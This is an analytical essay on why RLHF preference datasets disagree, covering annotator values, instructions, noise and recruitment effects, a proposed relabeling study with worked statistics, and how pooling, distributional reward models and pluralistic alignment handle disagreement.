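Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, with representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as "What are some productivity hacks?", and picked their favorite of four chatbot responses to each.

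Most sets of responses varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. Each set had a response for each end of the dimension, a balanced response and an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers scored a choice of one end as 0, the balanced response as 0.5 and the other end as 1, then averaged each person's scores.

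Scores varied widely within every country, but the five distributions looked much alike. The two dimensions separate countries in the World Values Survey, but they didn't explain differences between countries here. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the requests were about everyday matters. The World Values Survey covers topics such as God, abortion and national pride, and people who disagree about those may still want the same advice on public speaking. So known differences in national values aren't enough to explain a mismatch between, for example, an American preference dataset and an Indian one.

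The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the two dimensions. In English, nearly all the models scored toward the secular-rational and self-expression ends. Only 41% of people's scores were at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' answers match 41% of human preferences.

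That figure probably overstates the mismatch because it excludes every choice of the ordinary Llama answer. People picked that answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, so many were evidently happy with a typical model's answer when they had one to choose.

Leaving out those choices also makes individual scores noisy. About 14 of the 20 requests a person saw concerned these two dimensions. An American who picked the Llama answer 61% of the time would have five or six scored choices left, or about three per dimension if the requests were evenly divided. If everyone picked at random among the other three responses, averages of three choices would still have a standard deviation of 0.24 on the scale from 0 to 1. The models' scores average over many more requests, so they contain much less of this noise. Some of the variation within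 countries is therefore chance, and scoring each person twice, on separate halves of their choices, would help show how much.

The similarity between countries is better supported, because averages over 3,000 people are precise. But the share of people who picked the Llama answer differed by 26 points between the United States and India. This gap could reflect values, style or translation (half of the Indian participants read the survey in Hindi), and the survey doesn't separate these explanations.

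### How ordinary responses hide a difference

Labels can't record a difference in values if the responses are too alike, as in the earlier example of religious and secular replies to someone grieving. To test how this affects training, Zhang and colleagues simulated annotators with known values. For prompts from PRISM, they had GPT-4o choose the response that best expressed a given value, producing one set of labels that favored traditional responses and another that favored secular-rational ones. They trained chatbots on each set and measured how often a trained chatbot's answers expressed the value more strongly than the original chatbot's, where 50% means no change.

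The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B trained with direct preference optimization, which learns from choices without a separate reward model. Each column uses a different source of candidate responses.

| Value the labels favor | One model, ordinary sampling | 21 models, ordinary sampling (PRISM's own responses) | One model, asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
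| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Training the chatbot on labels that favored either traditional or secular-rational answers left it almost unchanged when the responses were ordinary ones from a single model. Using responses from 21 models increased the effect only a little, because the models all tend to express similar values. The effect was much larger when a single model wrote four deliberately different responses.

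The annotators of two ordinary datasets may have very different values even if models trained on those datasets agree with each other. Community Alignment could instead lead readers to overstate differences in values, because its responses are deliberately varied and its annotators may disagree more about them than about a chatbot's usual answers.

Language can also affect which differences a dataset records. Some of the 21 models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi than in English. Annotators could therefore see different responses to choose from in an English dataset than in a Hindi one, even with the same prompts and model.

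### What ten judgments of one prompt make possible

For the dataset itself, Zhang and colleagues used 3,603 other annotators, hired through a labeling company. They wrote many of their own prompts, but they also judged responses to a fixed set. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses. Differences between groups on these prompts can't come from what each group chose to ask.

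Several judgments per item also make it possible to calculate the excess disagreement between groups. With four responses to choose from, let s_k and t_k be the shares of the two groups that pick response k. Then

excess disagreement = ½ · Σ (s_k − t_k)²

With only two responses, this reduces to the (s − t)² given earlier. Suppose one group splits 40–30–20–10 over the four responses and the other splits 20–30–20–30. Two people from different groups disagree 76% of the time, and two from the same group disagree 72% of the time on average, so the excess is 4 percentage points.

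Ten judgments are too few to compare groups on a single prompt. If five men and five women each choose between two responses they like equally, the share picking the first response will typically differ by chance by about 32 points between the groups. Counting disagreements between pairs of people and averaging over many prompts avoids mistaking this noise for a group difference. The same calculation works for any grouping, such as age, politics or education.

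Comparing countries is harder. The researchers had 1,146 English prompts translated, so the 2,582 sets probably include several language versions of many prompts. Annotators in France and Brazil therefore read different texts, and possibly different responses. The company also required every annotator to know some English, so annotators in non-English-speaking countries aren't typical of their populations.

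### Letting a preference vary from person to person

Comparing groups reveals only the differences an investigator thinks to look for. Movva and colleagues also looked for differences between individuals, using the response features that WIMHF found in Community Alignment. Their earlier formula gave each feature one effect, β, for everybody. In a random-slopes model, each annotator a has a separate effect:

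Pr(A preferred) = σ(α + β_a · z + γ · ℓ), where β_a follows a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ

As before, z is the difference in the feature and ℓ is the difference in length. The mean β describes the average annotator, and τ describes how much annotators differ.

The researchers first estimated each annotator's effect separately, along with its standard error. Estimates from limited data would vary even if every annotator had the same preference, so the researchers then estimated τ, the standard deviation of the real differences between annotators. For example, if the separate estimates had a standard deviation of 0.50 and a typical standard error of 0.27, τ would be √(0.50² − 0.27²), or about 0.42.

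That value is for paragraphs over lists, the preference that varied most. The average effect was −0.37, so most annotators preferred lists, but the model estimates that 18% preferred paragraphs. The other percentages in the table follow from the same normal distribution.

| Feature of the response | Average effect (β) | Spread (τ) | Annotators with the opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
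| Drafted text without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Direct, practical suggestions | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| No discussion of food | 0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

The last row shows why the share of opponents can mislead. Annotators are divided about mentions of food, but hardly any of them care much either way. Formatting divided people more than sustainability or spirituality did, so two groups of annotators could easily differ over something as minor as bullet points.

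If individuals differ this much, a dataset with few annotators may have unusual labels by chance. Suppose two projects each recruit 28 people from the same population and everyone labels equally many items. With a τ of 0.42, the two groups' average effects for paragraphs would typically differ by about 0.11. Most of HH-RLHF's labels come from a group of that size, so small differences between HH-RLHF and another dataset may reflect only which individuals took part.

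Movva and colleagues also tested whether features had different effects in different demographic groups. Preferences about lists varied with age, education and gender, and reactions to sustainability varied with country and politics. However, these tests had no separate term for each annotator, so they treated all of a person's choices as independent. The simpler model of the sexism labels has the same weakness.

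The median annotator made 67 comparisons. If choices by the same person were correlated at just 0.05, those 67 would carry as much information about a group as 16 independent ones. The reported evidence is therefore weaker than it looks, although the clearest result, a link between politics and the reaction to cultural or spiritual reflections, may well hold after correcting for this correlation.

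### An education effect that was also a recruitment wave

In Community Alignment, Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models did much worse on unfamiliar pairs from annotators who had at most completed secondary school. This looked like another education effect, and could easily be taken to mean that less educated people want different things from a chatbot.

But almost all of these annotators joined in a second recruitment wave, in September and October 2025, which Meta ran partly to include more people with less education. The first wave was in April and May. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and other annotators in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. The most significant difference they found was in how Meta had recruited them. Education and recruitment wave overlap so closely in this group that we can't tell from its labels which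 one made its choices harder to predict.

This doesn't explain the education effects that Movva and colleagues found, because their data predates the second wave. People with different levels of education may well disagree about lists. Comparing college graduates from both waves would help explain Verhoeven and colleagues' result. If the graduates from the second wave are also unusually hard to predict, the cause is probably something about the wave, such as how the company recruited or trained people. If they are as predictable as those from the first wave, education becomes a more likely explanation.

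The same check would provide a baseline for comparing separate datasets. If graduates from one country, hired by one company for one task, choose differently five months apart, a difference of the same size between two unrelated datasets is weak evidence that their annotators have different values.

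## A relabeling study that separates the causes

Comparing existing datasets rarely isolates one cause, because the annotators, their instructions and the items all change together. An investigator can separate the causes by having both groups of annotators judge the same target items under both sets of instructions. With HH-RLHF as the source and LMArena as the target, this gives four conditions. Some crowdworkers like Anthropic's would judge LMArena's items under Anthropic's instructions and others under LMArena's, and LMArena users would be divided the same way.

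### The procedure

1. Draw a random sample of target items, including items where the model agrees with the target label.
2. Recruit people from both populations and randomly assign each person to one set of instructions.
3. Form two panels in each condition, with nobody on both. Each panel gives one judgment per item, so every item gets eight judgments.
4. Shuffle the items for each person and randomize which response appears first.
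5. Show each person a few items again, late in the task.
6. Write down the analysis before collecting any labels.

Relabeling only the items the model seems to get wrong would save money but bias the result. Suppose 80% of the target's annotators prefer one response and the model correctly predicts that preference. One in five of the original labels will still differ from the model's prediction. If the investigator relabels only those items, 80% of the new labels will match the prediction, so the annotators will appear to have changed their minds.

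Each person should see only one set of instructions because the first set could affect how they apply the second. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) randomly assigned each participant to text or audio for the same reason, in a comparison of preferences for written and spoken responses. Random assignment also means that a difference between groups from the same population must come from the instructions or from chance. Nobody can randomly assign people to be Anthropic crowdworkers or LMArena users, so a difference between populations could come from anything that distinguishes them.

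The two panels show how much people disagree when only the individuals differ. With a single panel, one strict annotator's habits could look like a trait of the whole population.

For the repeats, the investigator could copy *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical construction that annoys readers of research papers. For each annotator and batch, the researchers showed 40 items from early in the task again later, under new identifiers and mixed in with the remaining items. They used the repeats to measure drift and left them out of the main results.

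Fixing the analysis in advance matters because small choices can change the answer. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared expert and crowdworker labels in MultiPref, where two experts and two crowdworkers label each item. The groups picked opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of items, depending on the rule for items where two annotators from the same group disagreed. Jha also wrote decision rules beforehand, including one to report a null result and stop instead of adding chatbots until a ranking changed.

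The plan should also say whether slight preferences count. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on strong preferences after its repeats showed that slight ones were unreliable. Excluding slight preferences is reasonable when testing a model, but in a relabeling study it could remove many of the items on which instructions make a difference.

### Which comparison isolates which cause

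| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Model and source people under source instructions | Generalization error, plus noise in the source labels |
| Two panels in the same condition | Noise and differences between individuals |
| One person's first and second answers | Inconsistency within a person |
| Source people under source and target instructions | The effect of the instructions |
| Source and target people under the same instructions | The difference between populations |
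| New target panels and the original target labels | Anything that has changed since the original labeling |

Two populations given the same instructions may still differ for reasons other than values, since they may interpret the instructions differently. Tests for differential item functioning can help check for this, as can asking people what they took the criterion to mean.

If people from the target population judge under both sets of instructions, we can see whether the difference between populations depends on the question. Two groups might make the same choices under detailed rules about refusals but different ones when asked only which response they prefer. Labels collected under the rules would then miss a real disagreement between the groups.

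### A worked example

Suppose an investigator has the source dataset's annotators relabel 1,000 target items under the source instructions. The model contradicts the target labels on 380 items and the source labels on 200. The two sets of labels differ on 260 items, and the model contradicts the source label on 40 of these.

| | Model matches the source label | Model contradicts the source label |
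|---|---|---|
| Source and target labels agree | 580 | 160 |
| Source and target labels differ | 220 | 40 |

These counts fit the disagreement identity: 200 + 260 − 2 × 40 = 380. The model's labels match those of its source annotators on 220 of the 380 apparent errors and differ from both groups' labels on the other 160.

It would be easy to conclude that a difference between the groups causes 58% of the errors. But people in the same group disagree too. In this example, the two panels of source people differ on 17% of items under either set of instructions, and the two panels of target people differ on 19%. Even if the groups had identical preferences, their labels would differ on about 180 of the 1,000 items. Excess disagreement subtracts this background:

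| Comparison | Disagreement between groups | Average within groups | Excess | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source people and instructions, target people and instructions | 26% | 18% | 8 points | 1.1 |
| Source and target people, both under target instructions | 20% | 18% | 2 points | 0.8 |
| Source people, under source and target instructions | 24% | 17% | 7 points | 1.0 |

Changing the instructions therefore matters more than changing the people. The 2 and the 7 add up to 9, not the overall 8, because excess disagreement is an average of squared differences, and (a + b)² equals a² + b² only if the 2ab term is zero. Suppose 80% of source people choose the refusal in the mailbox example under source instructions and 40% under target instructions, while 50% of target people choose it under target instructions. The squared difference is 0.16 for the change of instructions and 0.01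 for the change of people, but only 0.09 overall, because changing the people partly reverses the effect of changing the instructions.

Some of the model's 20% error on source labels is unavoidable, because source people disagree with each other 17% of the time. By the earlier bounds, even a perfect model would mispredict 8.5% to 17% of their labels, which leaves 3 to 11.5 points of avoidable error. The lower figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the avoidable error could be zero. Collecting more votes from source people on a few hundred of the items would narrow the range by showing which items are close calls.

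The repeated items show how much of the disagreement within a group comes from people changing their own answers. If people in the source group change their answer on 12% of repeated items, the other 5 points of their 17-point disagreement come from stable differences between individuals. With 200 repeats from that group, the 12% would have a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

The 2-point gap between populations could also come entirely from a 45-point difference in choice rates on the 100 riskiest prompts. The analysis plan should therefore name a few types of prompt to examine separately, such as those where one response is a refusal.

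### Standard errors and sample size

With two responses per item and two panels per condition, there is a simple way to calculate excess disagreement. The investigator counts the items on which each group is unanimous but the groups chose opposite responses, then subtracts half the number of items on which both groups are split. If there are 110 of the former and 60 of the latter, the excess is (110 − 30) / 1,000, or 8%. Each item contributes 1, −½ or 0 to the average, so the standard error is

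√[(0.11 + 0.06/4 − 0.08²) / 1,000] ≈ 1.1 points

The other standard errors in the table also assume that both groups are split on 60 items. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between populations runs from about 0.4 to 3.6 points. This is weak evidence for a difference, and it becomes weaker after allowing for the choice of annotators.

The formula accounts only for chance in which items were sampled. Different people might also have chosen differently, and each person's choices are related to each other. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), for example, seven readers compared 60 pairs of texts. Estimating uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the pairs gave 10 statistically significant results, but resampling the readers gave only five. A relabeling study should resample both items and people, and use enough people for this to work.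 If each person judges 50 items, 1,000 items require 20 people per panel, or 160 in total.

Statisticians summarize the effect of related judgments as a design effect, the factor by which they increase the variance. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment on how people check AI suggestions, estimated a design effect of 1.25 from earlier annotations. The factor could be larger for preferences. With a design effect of 1.25, these are rough requirements for an 80% chance of detecting an excess at the usual 5% significance level:

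| True excess | Items, ignoring the design effect | Items, with a design effect of 1.25 | Judgments, including 5% repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 300 | 360 | 3,000 |
| 2 points | 1,300 | 1,600 | 13,400 |

If each judgment cost 50 cents, the smaller study would cost about $1,500 and the larger one $6,700. Expert annotators would cost much more.

### Patterns of results and their verdicts

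| Pattern | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The model contradicts source people more often than they contradict each other | The model has generalized badly |
| The model's error on source labels is between half the source panels' disagreement rate and the full rate | Unclear without more votes per item |
| The groups disagree with each other no more than their own members do | Noise explains the label differences |
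| Source people choose differently under the two sets of instructions, but both populations choose alike under the same set | The instructions explain the label differences |
| The populations differ under one set of instructions only | One set hides a disagreement, or the groups read the other set differently |
| The populations differ until the investigator defines the criterion more precisely | They probably read it differently, though they may still disagree about which definition is right |
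| The populations differ under both sets, their answers are stable, and they understand the criterion in the same way | Value disagreement |
| New target panels contradict the original target labels much more often than they contradict each other | Something has changed since the original labeling, so the new labels may not explain the original mismatch |

Several patterns can appear together. The worked example shows a large effect of instructions, a small difference between populations and probably some generalization error. Groups that appear to disagree about values can differ only in taste, so the investigator still has to look at which items they disagree on.

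### When the original annotators are gone

The people who labeled a dataset are often no longer available, and LMArena's voters are mostly anonymous. Replacements may differ from them in ways that the recruiting criteria don't cover. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI screened annotators for InstructGPT partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings, with a flexible cutoff at 75%. New recruits who haven't passed that test are a different population, even if they match the original annotators in nationality, education and pay. Even if they disagree with the model, it may have predicted the original annotators' choices correctly.

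One check is to have the replacement annotators relabel a few hundred items from the source dataset. If they disagree with the original labels about as often as they disagree with each other, they are probably reasonable substitutes. If they disagree with each other on 17% of items but with the original labels on 30%, their choices can't stand in for those of the original annotators.

Repeated labeling projects suggest that the choice of people matters more than a few months' delay. In *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023), Inel, Draws and Aroyo examined nine datasets that had been labeled more than once. For five of them, people judged which concepts were relevant to short news videos, in three rounds at least three months apart. Individuals often disagreed (agreement was 0.25 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect), but the average relevance scores from different rounds had correlations of 0.85 to 0.91.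 All three rounds had the same requirements for annotators, and some people may have taken part more than once.

Results were much less stable when the annotators came from different places. On a task about facial expressions, agreement ranged from 0.23 to 0.50 within groups from three cities, but was only 0.13 in an international group. The international group's average scores also correlated weakly with those from the cities. Agreement can vary even when annotators are recruited in similar ways. In five weekly rounds of labeling product reviews, each with new annotators, it ranged from 0.20 to 0.41. The majority answers didn't differ significantly between rounds, but there were only 20 reviews.

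Most preference judgments have less of a right answer than these tasks, so they may drift faster. People who have used better chatbots since the original labeling may now reject answers they once liked. Both populations should therefore label the items during the same weeks, so that any such change affects both. The original target labels then serve only to check for drift.

Relabeling can also remove context. LMArena visitors vote on answers to their own questions, but a new panel judges answers to someone else's. Showing the panel the full conversation helps, but they still won't know why the person asked. If a panel of new LMArena users disagrees with the original votes, this missing context is as plausible an explanation as drift.

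### Language models in place of people

Using language models instead of either population would be much cheaper. The best case for this comes from Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They asked people and models to estimate what share of a group would find an online comment toxic, then compared the estimates with direct judgments from at least 50 members of the group. For women's judgments, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. The models' estimates were steadier than individual votes, which are a noisy measure of a group's view.

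A relabeling study needs the difference between two groups on each item, which is harder to estimate. If a group splits 70–30, an average of four votes is typically off by 23 points. An excess of 2 points can come from differences of only 14 points, so model errors of that size could easily hide it or produce a false one. More votes from people reduce the error, but asking a model repeatedly helps much less because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Amin and colleagues tested estimates of the difference between men's and non-binary people's judgments of each comment, and human estimates were significantly better than those of most models. On a separate dataset, the model they tested also had larger errors for more specific groups and, generally, for less common ones.

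Telling a model whom to imitate can create false differences. Occhipinti and colleagues compared the change in a model's average rating with the real difference between a group and all annotators, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Group and task | Real difference | Average change in instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Black annotators, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
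| Asian annotators, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models exaggerated one difference, largely invented another and reversed the third. A study with simulated annotators could also miss a real disagreement. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that models often gave very similar answers when imitating groups that differ clearly in real life.

A model can be biased even when it is given no demographic profile. All three language models that Jha tested on MultiPref agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. They also reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of items when the responses swapped places. Changing only the answer format had a larger effect on one model, whose choices in the two formats matched on just 47% of items.

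Language models may still help with planning, for example by finding types of prompt on which the groups might differ, but the conclusion should rest on human judgments. If the investigator samples those types of prompt more heavily, the analysis has to give them less weight so that the results represent the whole dataset.

Paid annotators may also use language models to do the labeling without saying so. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) asked readers to explain each choice in two or three sentences and screened the explanations for signs of AI writing. It also flagged readers whose explanations were generic or contradicted their choices. Similar checks would help keep a relabeling study from measuring a chatbot's preferences instead of the annotators'.

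### The nearest real studies

None of the studies discussed here has two populations make the same preference judgment under each of two sets of instructions. MultiPref comes close to meeting the population requirement. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes its experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field.

Jha limited the main analysis to the 2,885 of MultiPref's 10,461 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs, counting a tie as a label, and picked opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha found similar results for MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark for which its creators and recruited experts had judged the same answers. Those groups gave different labels on 30.5% of 246 comparable items and picked opposite winners on 8.5%.

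Jha treats the 9.2% as a minimum because unanimous items are probably easier than average, but noise can also produce opposite winners, so the difference between experts and crowdworkers could be smaller. If everyone came from one population in which 70% prefer response A, two separate pairs of people who were each unanimous would pick opposite winners 26% of the time. This kind of noise is probably common, since the two experts in MultiPref disagreed with each other on 50.1% of items. A better measure of the difference between the groups would be how much they disagree beyond what noise alone would produce.

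Findeis and colleagues provide a clearer baseline by splitting each group's MultiPref labels into two sets, much like the two panels in a relabeling study. The preference for longer answers measured 0.30 and 0.32 in the expert sets and 0.37 in both non-expert sets. Two sets from the same group never differed by more than 0.02 on the traits compared, so the gap between experts and non-experts is probably real, but it may not reflect different tastes. The experts' preferences for structured formatting and formal language were also weaker by roughly similar proportions, and noisier labels or more frequent ties among experts would produce the same pattern.

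| Study | What varies | What a relabeling study would add |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Experts and crowdworkers | A second set of instructions and hidden repeats |
| *Cross-replication Reliability* | Annotators in three cities | Preference judgments and a second set of instructions |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | A second set of instructions and the same text for everyone |
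| *Bias in the Loop* | Eight randomly assigned conditions | Preference judgments and a second population |
| *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* | Trained and general readers, and two questions | Two sets of instructions for the same judgment |

In *Cross-replication Reliability*, annotators in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur labeled facial expressions in the same videos, using the same platform and task layout. For sadness, agreement between Mexico City and Budapest (0.47) was almost as high as agreement within each city (0.51 and 0.52). For contentment, agreement was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, but about zero between them. Each group was fairly consistent but applied the label to different faces. The groups may have seen the faces differently or understood the word "contentment" differently, and the study has no second set of instructions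 to help separate these explanations.

The results for awe show why agreement within groups matters. Agreement was only 0.08 between Mexico City and Budapest, but it was just 0.12 within each city. Dividing the between-city figure by the square root of the product of the two within-city figures gives 0.69, where 1 would mean that the cities differ only through noise. Most of the apparent conflict over awe was therefore disagreement within each city.

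The study of readers comes closest to the full design. People with graduate training in creative writing and general readers with a college education compared the same pairs of excerpts, each pair containing one by a human and one by AI. They judged which excerpt was better written and, separately, which better captured a particular author's style. These are different qualities, and participants saw a sample of the author's own writing only when judging style, so a change in their answers wouldn't show how two sets of instructions affect the same judgment. To adapt the design to the mailbox example, an investigator would keep the request and both responses the same and change only the instructions, telling people either to prefer a polite refusal or to choose the answer they like best.

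## What to do with each kind of disagreement

A relabeling study costs thousands of dollars, so it's worth running only if the result changes what a developer does next. It usually should, because a fix for one cause of disagreement tends not to help with another and sometimes does harm.

| Cause | Repair | What happens if the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model has generalized badly | Broader training data, or regularization such as representation anchoring | If the groups really differ, the developer gets a model that predicts source annotators better and target annotators no better |
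| Noise | More votes per item, and repeated items | If the outvoted annotators meant what they chose, the dataset loses a minority's view |
| Instructions, or different readings of them | A more explicit criterion, then new labels | If people disagree about the criterion itself, the new wording takes one side |
| Value disagreement | Separate models, one model that takes the group or value as an input, or a decision about whose preference to follow | If the difference came from the responses or the interface, the chatbot treats an artifact as somebody's value |

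The first repair usually has to be repeated. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a chatbot trained to score well on a reward model may start writing responses unlike any the reward model was trained on, so developers have to collect new comparisons in rounds. For conflicts over safety, the same work recommends guidelines tied to a specific policy and a separate label for each rule. Those labels would also let a later investigator see which rule led to each choice.

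A minority's view can look like noise. Personal-LLM, a dataset that Dong and colleagues used, has eight simulated users, one of whom agrees with the majority's choice only 33% of the time. A project that dropped annotators for disagreeing too often would drop this one first. But the simulated users never contradict themselves, so all of this user's disagreements reflect real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues may have made a similar mistake with real people when they filtered PluriHarms for consistency.

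The opposite mistake preserves something nobody values. A developer who mistook Community Alignment's penalty on sustainability for a value might build a chatbot that leaves out environmental costs even when someone asks about them.

### What pooling does

Developers often pool the datasets and train one model without choosing a repair, so the training formula determines how the disagreement is resolved. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count when there is hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the model's input, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they had. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of the vote against the others.

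Suppose a pooled dataset has three responses to the mailbox request: the explanation, the refusal and a suggestion to call the post office. LMArena users cast 60% of the votes and rank the explanation first, then the suggestion, then the refusal. HH-RLHF workers cast the other 40% and rank the suggestion first, then the refusal, then the explanation.

| Response | Against the explanation | Against the suggestion | Against the refusal | Average |
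|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Suggestion | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers the explanation to each of the others, but the suggestion has the highest average, so the model scores it highest. The best-fitting scores give the explanation a 42% chance of beating the suggestion, when the true figure is 60%. More data won't help, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data. The error comes from fitting one set of scores to two groups, though it would look like bad generalization to someone who tested this model on new LMArena votes.

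The outcome also depends on which responses the dataset includes. Without the refusal, the explanation wins 60–40, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Borda count can even reward dishonesty. If the LMArena users pretended to prefer the refusal to the suggestion, the explanation would win with an average of 60%, against 50% for the refusal and 40% for the suggestion.

The theorem assumes that annotators compare every pair of responses equally often and that the model can give each response any score. Real datasets usually have only two responses per prompt, so what a real model learns also depends on how it generalizes between prompts. Still, the result shows that pooling isn't neutral. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the more general point that every formula for learning from preferences amounts to a rule for making collective decisions.

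Votes also don't show how much a choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot that asks students whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for college. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of students who need it, while the other 80% each lose one point because it clutters the answer. Showing it gains the average student 1.2 points, but 80% of students vote against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefits from comparisons alone. They also warn that giving more weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

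### Scores that keep the disagreement

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of scores instead of a single one. In the simpler version, the model predicts an average score μ and a spread σ for each response, and the probability that A beats B is

Pr(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version predicts a probability for each of several fixed score levels. With either one, the researchers can calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from the responses themselves. The rest comes from hidden context.

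They tested this on HH-RLHF without telling the model whether an item came from the helpfulness half or the harmlessness half. In the simpler version, r² was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for both. The method therefore detected the conflict between the halves, but it can't identify the cause. Here the cause was different instructions, but two groups with different values could lower r² in the same way. So a low r² is a reason to run a relabeling study to find the cause.

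The researchers also tested whether a range of scores makes a reward model safer. They used pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response higher.

| Model | Trained on | Favors the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
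| Standard | Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Score levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range improved safety only when combined with risk aversion, which here means ranking responses by a score near the bottom of their range (the 1st percentile). Risk aversion lowered helpfulness by two points compared with the standard model.

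Risk aversion is also a choice of values, since it nearly gives a veto to whoever likes a response least. That seems right when the objection is that a response helps a burglar. But a small group that objects to any discussion of contraception would get the same near-veto.

There is a technical problem with these ranges too, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. If someone doubles every average and every spread, all the predicted choices stay the same, so comparisons alone can't determine how large the spreads are. The researchers' solution is to add two judgments of each response on its own: whether it clears a low bar τ₁ and whether it clears a high bar τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the shares of people who say yes, then

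spread = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

average = τ₁ + spread × z₁

If the bars are at −1 and 1, and 84% of people say a response clears the low one and 16% say it clears the high one, its average is 0 and its spread is 1. If the shares for another response are 60% and 40%, its average is also 0, but its spread is about 4. A vote between the two would split 50–50, so it wouldn't show that people disagree much more about the second.

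The practical results are mixed. Fang and colleagues trained small reward models on MultiPref and tested them on RewardBench. A standard model scored 71.7%, one with unanchored ranges 73.2%, and the anchored ones 78.4% to 82.1%. On another benchmark, PPE-P, two of the anchored models scored 56.3% and 58.2%, below the standard model's 59.3%. The anchor judgments came from other AI models rather than people. The gains on RewardBench may therefore reflect what those models had already learned about good answers, and the spreads may not match how much people disagree. A better test would have several annotators judge whether each response clears the bars.

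Some of these models aren't meant for value disagreement. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also predicts a distribution for each response, but the distribution is meant to capture variation that doesn't change which response people prefer, so it doesn't cover people who would choose opposite responses.

### Treating disagreement as drift

In 2023, Zeng and colleagues proposed nearly the reverse. Their method, MORE (for multi-objective reward learning), assumes that people share a common reward and that each dataset departs from it:

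score = shared reward + drift

At each training step, MORE calculates how each dataset would change the model. It then weights the datasets to make the combined change as small as possible. Changes common to all the datasets remain, while opposite ones tend to cancel. If one dataset would raise the refusal's score by 2 and another would lower it by 1, weights of one third and two thirds leave the score unchanged.

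On the five datasets described earlier, MORE was about as accurate as ordinary pooling, but its predicted probabilities were closer to the actual ones. With Llama 2 7B, the average gap between the two fell from 0.018 to 0.008 on Anthropic's helpfulness data and from 0.039 to 0.021 on its harmlessness data. On the other three datasets, MORE's probabilities were slightly less close than those of models trained on each dataset alone.

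MORE makes sense if the datasets differ mainly in their shortcuts, such as a preference for long answers in one project. If they differ in values, MORE discards the disputed preferences as drift, and the developer may never learn that anyone held them. A variance-aware model at least shows that a response is divisive. But neither model records which group holds which preference, so neither can give the two groups different answers.

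### Ways to serve people who disagree

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build AI systems for people who want different things. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews 70 works on this and related topics and distinguishes three forms: Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. It treats personalization as a related but separate goal. Another option is social choice, which uses a vote or similar procedure to pick one answer for everybody.

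| Option | What the chatbot does on a divided question | What this assumes about the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents the range of reasonable answers | The annotators saw those answers, and someone has checked which ones are reasonable |
| Steerable pluralism | Follows a value, role or group that someone specifies | The labels record which value or group each choice belongs to |
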